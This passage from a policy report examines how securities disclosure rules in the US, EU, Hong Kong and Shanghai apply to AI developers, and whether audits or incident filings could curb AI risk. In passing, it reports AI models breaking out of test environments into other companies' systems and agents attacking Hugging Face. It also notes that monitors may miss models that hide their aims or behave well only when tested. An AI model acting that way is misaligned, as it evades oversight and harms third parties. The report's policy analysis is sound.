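| Nasdaq only, as a foreign company | Promptly, under Nasdaq's rule | Yes, on the same conditions as a US company |

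In the EU, the developer would have a weak argument that the inquiry is a process in stages and its findings are the final event, because the break-in is over and the executives already expect it to move the price. The developer would do better to rely on the conditions for delay. It could say that early publication would invite others to attack the same weakness, but it would have to explain why that would harm its own interests as well as the payment company's.

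Hong Kong's exceptions are narrower. A company can keep inside information confidential if it concerns an unfinished negotiation or a trade secret, for example, but a completed break-in is neither. The duty to disclose also covers information that one of the company's officers should have learned on the job. A developer therefore can't excuse its silence by saying its executives didn't know about a break-in if a reasonable reporting system would have alerted them.

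Investors' rights to sue over missing or late disclosures also vary. In the United States, they can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence. German law lets investors claim damages from a company that wrongly fails to publish inside information. Volkswagen's shareholders have spent years in court arguing that the company should have told them sooner about software it used to cheat on emissions tests. In the UK, investors can sue over a delay in disclosure only if it was dishonest.

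However, none of these six systems would normally require an announcement if the break-in were too small to affect the share price. Alphabet would probably have had no duty to announce Gemini's break-ins even if it had been listed in Frankfurt. A general duty covers more kinds of event than a list does, but, like a list, it can miss harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the share price.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

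Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) and began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later, according to Japan Today's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls them the world's first two pure AI companies to go public.

Both used Chapter 18C of the exchange's listing rules, which lets companies in fields such as AI list even if they can't pass the ordinary financial tests. A company with at least HK$250 million of revenue in its latest audited year counts as "commercial". One with less counts as "pre-commercial" and needs a higher valuation and enough working capital to cover at least 125% of its costs for the next year. MiniMax listed as a pre-commercial company. Its 2025 revenue of $79 million was up 158.9% (Global Times' *AI start-up MiniMax plans secondary listing after HK IPO* (2026)), so its 2024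 revenue was about $30.5 million, or HK$238 million, just below the threshold.

Hong Kong prospectuses also contain risk factors, which commonly fill 40 pages or more, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus and 93 in Anthropic's. MiniMax disclosed a common risk for start-ups: it had made operating losses since it was founded and might continue to do so. Its net loss grew from $73.7 million in 2022 to $465.2 million in 2024, and reached $512 million in the first nine months of 2025. Its operating expenses had risen mainly because it was buying more cloud computing for training.

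MiniMax also told investors that it wants to build AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Anthropic, which has a similar ambition, warned that such systems could be catastrophic. Press coverage of the Chinese prospectuses mentions no comparable warning and focuses on losses, competition, computing costs and lawsuits. Disney and other entertainment companies, for example, are suing MiniMax for copyright infringement.

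Part of the difference may come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's prospectus had to match years of public warnings by its executives, while Zhipu and MiniMax had fewer such warnings to match. Their models were also behind the best American ones, which gave them some reason to treat catastrophe as a distant problem. But Zhipu releases many of its models for anyone to download, so it can't withdraw them if someone finds a dangerous use.

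US export controls are a more immediate problem for Zhipu. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to it. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that US officials alleged the company was working with China's military. Anthropic also warned investors about export restrictions, but those restrictions affected who could use its models, whereas Zhipu's problem is getting chips to train its own.

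The prospectuses give details of the two companies' ties to the state. ChinaTalk found that public-sector clients, including telecommunications companies, provided 43% of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own machines in the first nine months of 2025. Both companies disclosed their government grants year by year. These figures may be more useful than a general warning about regulation to outsiders trying to work out how much influence Beijing has over a developer.

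### Their first reports as listed companies

Hong Kong requires reports every six months, not every quarter. A company's accounts can make it look worse off than it is. MiniMax's first annual report, *Annual Report 2025* (2026), lists $3.74 billion of liabilities and only $1.09 billion of assets at the end of December. Most of the gap probably comes from preferred shares, which companies often have to record as debt if investors can demand their money back. Such shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists, and MiniMax listed nine days after the date of these accounts.

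Zhipu's revenue was 953.9 million yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, but it spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development (The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026)). Its net loss narrowed to 2 billion yuan. In August it released a cheaper model, which it said it had tested entirely on Chinese-made chips. This claim gives investors some evidence that Zhipu can cope with export controls, but testing a model on domestic chips is much easier than training a frontier model on them.

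The Standard also reports that Zhipu claimed its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding security flaws in software, though it did worse at exploiting the more complex ones. Zhipu presented this as a way to stand out from competitors, but the result is also safety information because the same ability would help an attacker.

### What Shanghai asks

No company devoted purely to large language models is known to have listed in mainland China. Several chipmakers have, as have some broader technology companies that develop these models, including iFlytek. Zhipu and MiniMax are preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. In June 2026 the exchange clarified how AI developers with little revenue could qualify (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*).

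To list under the fifth standard of Shanghai's STAR Market, a developer must have a clear technical advantage, a large potential market and the necessary government approvals. It must also have released at least one large model that is already in large-scale use when the developer applies, according to 上海证券报's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax"回A"有望提速*. The approvals could give officials a say over safety before a listing, which the SEC doesn't have. But China's approval of AI services has focused heavily on what chatbots say, including about politics, so it doesn't necessarily test whether a model might escape control.

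Zhipu wants to raise 15 billion yuan and spend 12 billion of it on its general-purpose models (财经网, *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为"辅导验收"，拟募资150亿元*, 2026). It denied July media reports that it had withdrawn, and said its shareholders had approved the plan on 22 June (可, *智谱回应"A股上市辅导撤回"传闻*, 2026). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also moving towards an IPO, according to Global Times (*China's Unitree Robotics sets August 10 subscription for Shanghai IPO*, 2026).

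If Zhipu listed in Shanghai, its investors would get information more often, because mainland companies also report on the first and third quarters. Chinese law requires a company listed both at home and abroad to simultaneously publish at home whatever it discloses abroad. Zhipu would therefore also have to announce in Shanghai any break-in it had to announce in Hong Kong.

### Foreign companies listed in the United States

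A foreign developer that lists in New York can avoid many of the SEC's requirements if it counts as a "foreign private issuer". A company incorporated abroad qualifies if US residents hold no more than half its votes. If they hold more, it can still qualify, provided that most of its directors and most of its executives are foreign, most of its assets are abroad, and it is run mainly from abroad. Anthropic couldn't qualify by reincorporating in Ireland, because its founders control most of the votes and run the company from San Francisco.

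| | US company | Foreign private issuer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual report | Form 10-K, within 60 to 90 days | Form 20-F, within four months |
| Interim accounts | Form 10-Q for three quarters | Half-yearly accounts, under exchange rules |
| Sudden events | Form 8-K for events on the SEC's list | Form 6-K for material news that it publishes or must publish abroad |
| Shareholder votes | SEC proxy rules | Mostly home-country rules |
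| Selective disclosure | Regulation FD applies | Exempt from Regulation FD |

Foreign private issuers mostly use Form 6-K to pass on information that they have published, or must publish, elsewhere. If a developer is also listed in Hong Kong, American investors benefit from Hong Kong's stricter duty. If it is listed only on Nasdaq, it may have little to pass on. In June 2025 the SEC asked for comments on narrowing the definition of a foreign private issuer, partly because many of these companies' shares now trade almost entirely in the United States.

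Mistral, the French developer, would face this choice if it went public. In September 2026, its chief financial officer said that an IPO was an option but that the timing was "still up in the air", according to CNA's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. If Mistral listed in Paris, Article 17 would require it to announce a price-sensitive break-in as soon as possible, or meet the conditions for delay. If it listed only on Nasdaq, Article 17 wouldn't apply, and the main duty to announce the break-in would come from the exchange.

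## Could disclosure rules be made into a deliberate brake on AI development?

The SEC can hold up a share offering because the registration statement is incomplete or misleading, but not because the company's product is dangerous. Using disclosure to slow AI development would therefore require new rules, and the stronger proposals would require an act of Congress.

### How the SEC can stop an offering

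SEC staff usually get what they want by asking questions, as they did with Anthropic's drafts, but the 1933 Act also gives the SEC formal powers. If a registration statement is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, the SEC can hold a hearing and refuse to let it take effect. If it later finds a material misstatement or omission, it can issue a stop order, even after the shares have begun trading. The company can get the order lifted by correcting the statement.

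Suppose a developer wrote in its prospectus that it tests every model for biological misuse, and the SEC learned that it had skipped the tests on its newest one. The SEC could issue a stop order to hold up the offering until the developer corrected the statement. But the developer could correct it by admitting it had skipped the tests, and then sell the shares.

The SEC can also decline to speed up a registration statement's effective date. The statute requires it to consider the public interest as well as the protection of investors, and for years it used this power to keep mandatory arbitration out of public offerings. A future SEC could try to use it to promote AI safety. But a company can go ahead anyway by waiting twenty days, as the travel-software company Navan did during the government shutdown of October 2025. Outside a shutdown, a company would usually have to set its price before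 the twenty days began, which few banks would accept. So a refusal could delay an offering considerably, though a court might well find that the SEC had misused its power.

The SEC has less leverage after a company lists. It can suspend trading for up to ten business days, but this hurts shareholders and doesn't stop the company from training models. According to A&O Shearman, an SEC proposal would let nearly all listed companies, including new ones, use shelf registration, which lets a company register shares once and sell them in batches later. Many of these registrations would take effect automatically. If the SEC adopts the proposal, Anthropic could probably raise billions more without waiting for staff review.

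### The limits on new disclosure topics

The 1933 Act lists 32 items that a registration statement must contain, such as the company's business, its material contracts and its accounts. It also lets the SEC require other information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Read broadly, those words could cover almost anything about an AI model.

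The SEC now reads its authority to require disclosure narrowly. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), it argues that any new disclosure item must resemble the ones Congress listed, which concern a company's business or finances. It adds that its role does not include requiring information that political interests want "for the purpose of influencing business practices". A rule openly meant to slow AI development would fail this test, so its sponsors would have to defend it as a way to inform investors.

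The SEC set out this view to justify withdrawing its own climate rule. In March 2024 the commissioners voted three to two to make companies report climate risks and, for many larger companies, material greenhouse-gas emissions. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule a month later. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind the rule. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, mostly form letters, and that the SEC was still reviewing them at the end of August. The rule never took effect, and no court has decided whether it was lawful.

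An AI rule could avoid one of the SEC's main objections to the climate rule, that it applied to almost every listed company. The SEC accepts that it has sometimes required disclosures tailored to the risks of a particular industry, and a rule for frontier developers would affect only a handful of companies. But the SEC also objected that the climate rule pressed companies to set up special systems for managing one kind of risk, which it says is a matter for state corporate law. A rule about how boards oversee AI safety would face the same objection. Its supporters could reply that the SEC has required companies since 2023 to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity.

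A future SEC could return to the broader reading, but courts would not have to accept it. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they have had to interpret such statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

The First Amendment also limits what a government can make companies say. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. The court said the state probably could not make companies report climate-related financial risk, because this requires subjective predictions on a politically contested issue. According to Simpson Thacher (2026), the court applied a milder test to the emissions requirement than to the risk requirement,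 which faced strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass.

By this reasoning, a law could probably make a developer report how many times its models broke into other companies' systems, but might not be able to make it estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The ruling is preliminary and concerns state law, and courts have often been more lenient toward federal securities disclosure rules. But courts also limit what Congress can make companies say. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule, ordered by Congress, on minerals from war zones in central Africa, because that part made companies state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free".

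### Auditing AI safety like a set of accounts

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has proposed the most developed plan for using securities law to make AI developers safer. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times), she suggests that independent auditors regularly assess developers' critical safety controls and that regulators scrutinise any material weaknesses. She bases the plan on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

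Section 404 of that act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them. A typical control is a rule that two people must approve any large payment. The auditor checks whether the rule would catch errors if people followed it, then picks a few dozen payments and looks for both approvals. If the auditor finds a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness" and must disclose it.

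Zhang argues that AI safety depends partly on how well a company is organised, which this kind of audit is meant to improve. She points out that Anthropic's four break-ins resulted from miscommunication with its testing partner and badly configured tests. An auditor could have checked for both problems. The table gives examples of what an AI-safety auditor might test.

| Control | What an auditor could check | What would remain unknown |
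| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation of tests | Whether staff confirmed that each sampled test had no internet connection | Whether a more capable model could get out anyway |
| Protection of model weights | Who can copy them, and whether the logs show unexplained access | Whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them |
| Monitoring of agents | How much of their activity the company records, and how fast staff respond to alerts | Whether the monitor would notice a model that hides its aims |
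| Tests before release | Whether the company ran every test its policy requires and kept the results | Whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test |
| Decision to release | Whether the right people saw the results and had the authority to refuse | Whether the company set its safety threshold at the right level |

The last column shows why there is no accepted standard for such audits. Financial auditors can check a company's figures against detailed accounting rules and judge an error by its size in dollars. In 2002 they also had a widely used framework for internal controls, which a group of accounting bodies had published ten years earlier. For AI, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its systems, but it doesn't set how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a company may release a model. Researchers can't yet measure that likelihood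 reliably.

Sampling is also less useful when a single failure matters. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. An auditor who picked 60 of those runs at random would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of including at least one of the six, and would have needed to examine more than 15,000 for an even chance. A good auditor would do better by looking for the open internet connection, which was a fault whether or not the model exploited it and was probably present in far more than six runs.

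There may also be too few qualified auditors, and developers would be paying them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership to expand independent AI assessment. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $27 million from Enron for other services in 2000, slightly more than it earned for the audit. Congress responded by restricting what else auditors could sell to their clients and by creating a board to inspect auditors. AI-safety auditors would need similar rules.

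Only Congress clearly has the power to impose such audits, since the SEC now regards this kind of requirement as an intrusion on state law. Even if Congress did so, a bad result wouldn't by itself stop a company from developing or releasing a model. Companies with material weaknesses in their financial controls keep operating while they fix them, which sometimes takes years. An audit would slow development only if fixing the weaknesses took time, if investors or customers reacted strongly, or if the law banned releases without a clean opinion, which would amount to licensing.

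The SEC is proposing to reduce the financial audits that Zhang wants to copy. Accounting Today's *SEC proposes to simplify reporting and auditing requirements* reports that a company would not enter the strictest reporting class until at least 60 months after its IPO, whatever its size. Until then, it would not need an auditor's opinion on its financial controls. Cleary (2026) points out that the proposal would give this relief to large companies that can't get it today. Under current rules, Anthropic should need its first such opinion in early 2028. If the new rule applied to companies that have already listed, it could wait until after November 2031.

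### A filing for AI incidents

The SEC could instead add an item to Form 8-K that requires developers to report AI safety incidents within four business days. The SEC would have to choose between two kinds of trigger for the reporting requirement.

The first would cover only material incidents. This would fit the SEC's current view of its powers, because news of a serious incident keeps investors up to date on the business. But Alphabet could still have stayed silent about Gemini's break-ins by treating them as immaterial.

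The second would cover any incident of a defined kind, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's systems. Under it, Alphabet would have had to report within days of finding out. Congress had to pass a law to create a similar duty for mine owners, and an AI version would be open to challenge without one.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that expected each discovery to require a public filing might skip the kind of review that uncovered Anthropic's break-ins. Congress or the SEC could require regular searches, or promise lenient treatment for incidents that a company finds on its own. A public filing could also help attackers if it were due before the victim had fixed the security hole.

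The mining evidence suggests that standard, prominent reports can make companies more careful, but they would do this through added costs and embarrassment, without stopping work. Private developers don't file 8-Ks, so the rule would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### The advisory committee's recommendation

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a milder proposal on 4 December 2025, when it voted to advance a recommendation on AI disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of AI inside the company and in consumer products. It complained that a "lack of consistency" made companies hard to compare.

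The SEC could do most of this without a new law. A draft quoted in TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) would have added guidance to four existing items of Regulation S-K, including Item 303 and the items on a company's business and cybersecurity.

The recommendation would do little to slow frontier AI development because it is mainly about companies that use AI. It might help an investor compare two banks' chatbots, but Anthropic already discloses far more about its models than the committee asked for.

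Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, rejected the idea the same day. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his view that companies must already disclose such information if it is material. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him saying that "investors can rely on our current principles-based rules". The committee can only advise. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) describes its recommendation as unlikely to produce new rules, though companies could use it as a guide to good practice.

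### Reporting by very large private companies

None of these proposals would apply to OpenAI while it stays private and below the threshold of 2,000 holders of record. Congress could change that by basing the duty to report on a company's size. Senator Jack Reed introduced a bill along these lines in 2022, but it did not pass.

The SEC could itself extend the disclosure duty to more developers, because the statute lets it define "held of record". For example, it could count the people behind each investment vehicle, but a developer could still avoid the duty by raising money from a few sovereign wealth funds. Only a test based on revenue or value would reliably cover such a developer, and Congress would have to enact it.

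Britain shows that such a duty is workable. Limited companies there must file annual accounts on a public register even if they have never sold shares to the public, and Google DeepMind's main British company does so. But these accounts are much less detailed than a 10-K and contain little about safety.

Opponents argue that buyers in a private funding round can look after themselves and don't need the law's protection. That is a reasonable objection to a securities law, but a weaker one if the law is meant to inform the public about companies whose failures could hurt people who never invested. If Congress accepted that purpose, though, it would be easier to require safety information directly than to make OpenAI publish a full 10-K, including its executives' pay.

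### No share sale without a licence

A more drastic idea is to postpone AI developers' public offerings until Congress creates a licensing system for advanced models. Congress could pass such a moratorium, but the SEC has no authority to impose one.

US law normally regulates dangerous products separately from the sale of shares in the companies that make them. Moderna listed in December 2018, two years before regulators authorised its first product, a Covid vaccine. Investors could buy its shares during that time, but the company couldn't sell the vaccine until officials had reviewed the evidence. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer would need a licence to train or release a model, but could still sell shares without one.

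A moratorium on offerings would work mainly by limiting how much money AI developers could raise. It might have made little difference to OpenAI in March 2026, when private investors committed $122 billion, but it would probably hurt more now that such investors are less willing to buy. Anthropic and SpaceX have already listed, so unless the moratorium also covered later share sales, it would handicap OpenAI and leave two of its main competitors free to spend what they had raised.

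The moratorium could also last indefinitely, since Congress has not agreed on a licensing system. Supporters might welcome that, but it would give developers a reason to look for money abroad, possibly from governments with their own plans for AI.

### Where policy is heading

The SEC under Atkins wants more companies to go public. He points out that the number listed on US exchanges has fallen from about 7,800 in 1997 to 4,700. In a December 2025 speech, he said that required disclosure should be the "minimum effective dose" for an informed investment decision (Winston & Strawn's *Chairman Atkins' NYSE Speech And The SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025)). In March 2026 he applied this view to AI, saying that "disclosure checklists" are no substitute for asking what is material (Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* (2026)).

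Large AI offerings help Atkins reach this goal. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that 583 companies had gone public in his first 18 months and raised about $208 billion. SpaceX's $75 billion would be more than a third of that total.

Several of the SEC's current projects would reduce what AI developers disclose or what shareholders can do about it:

- **Half-yearly reports.** The SEC's proposal would let companies replace their quarterly reports with a new Form 10-S, due 40 or 45 days after the first half of the year ends, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*.
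- **A shorter Regulation S-K.** The SEC's staff appear to be reviewing the regulation line by line to remove requirements that produce immaterial information. In November 2026 the SEC proposed changes to the rules on executive pay.
- **Shareholder proposals.** In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which entitles shareholders to make them.

These changes may not last. A&O Shearman notes that the current administration is entering its final two years and that recent changes of president have often brought reversals.

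The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court.

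Sarbanes-Oxley has the same three elements, plus auditing standards, a board that inspects the auditors, and prison sentences for executives who knowingly certify false reports. The accord has none of these additions, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and give it little to examine. But the accord includes OpenAI, which an amendment to Sarbanes-Oxley probably wouldn't cover until it listed its shares.

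Securities law could make the accord slightly stronger. If Anthropic told investors that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls when the auditor had found serious gaps, shareholders could sue over the statement. Anthropic could avoid the risk by saying as little as possible about the audit.

### The reward for staying private

Every additional duty on listed developers makes staying private more attractive. DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026) summarises the SEC's concern, which it raised against the climate rule, that heavy requirements discourage companies from going public or staying public. The SEC hopes that half-yearly reporting will have the opposite effect, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026).

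After Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, many more companies "went dark", meaning that they stopped reporting to the SEC while outsiders still owned some of their shares. Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Wang (2008) linked part of this increase to the new law. These were mostly small companies, for which an audit was a serious expense. The auditor's fee would matter little to a developer worth a trillion dollars, but delays and having to reveal its plans to competitors might matter a great deal.

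Heavier safety duties for listed companies would tend to miss the developers that can most easily do without public money. Suppose public investors would pay 10% more per share than private ones. A developer raising $20 billion could then sell about 9% fewer shares by listing, which would save its existing owners about $1.8 billion. A developer raising $100 billion would save its owners about $9.1 billion. If the new duties cost each listed developer $5 billion in delays and expenses, the first would stay private and the second would list.

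If Congress announced in January that listed developers would face strict new audits, OpenAI could avoid them by postponing its listing again. Anthropic could not realistically buy back shares worth more than a trillion dollars to do the same. The law would then impose its costs on Anthropic, which had already opened its accounts to the public, while OpenAI could avoid those costs by keeping its accounts private.

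If OpenAI stayed private, it might use its freedom from public shareholders to pause training. It could also speed up development without telling anyone, and outsiders would have little evidence of which it was doing.

Lawmakers could avoid rewarding private ownership by applying safety duties to every developer above a certain size. California's emissions law similarly covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, whether or not they are listed. The state's AI law, SB 53, applies based on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. OpenAI could not avoid such duties by postponing its IPO. Supporters would have to justify the law by the harm AI could do to the public, because many of the companies covered would have no public shareholders to protect.
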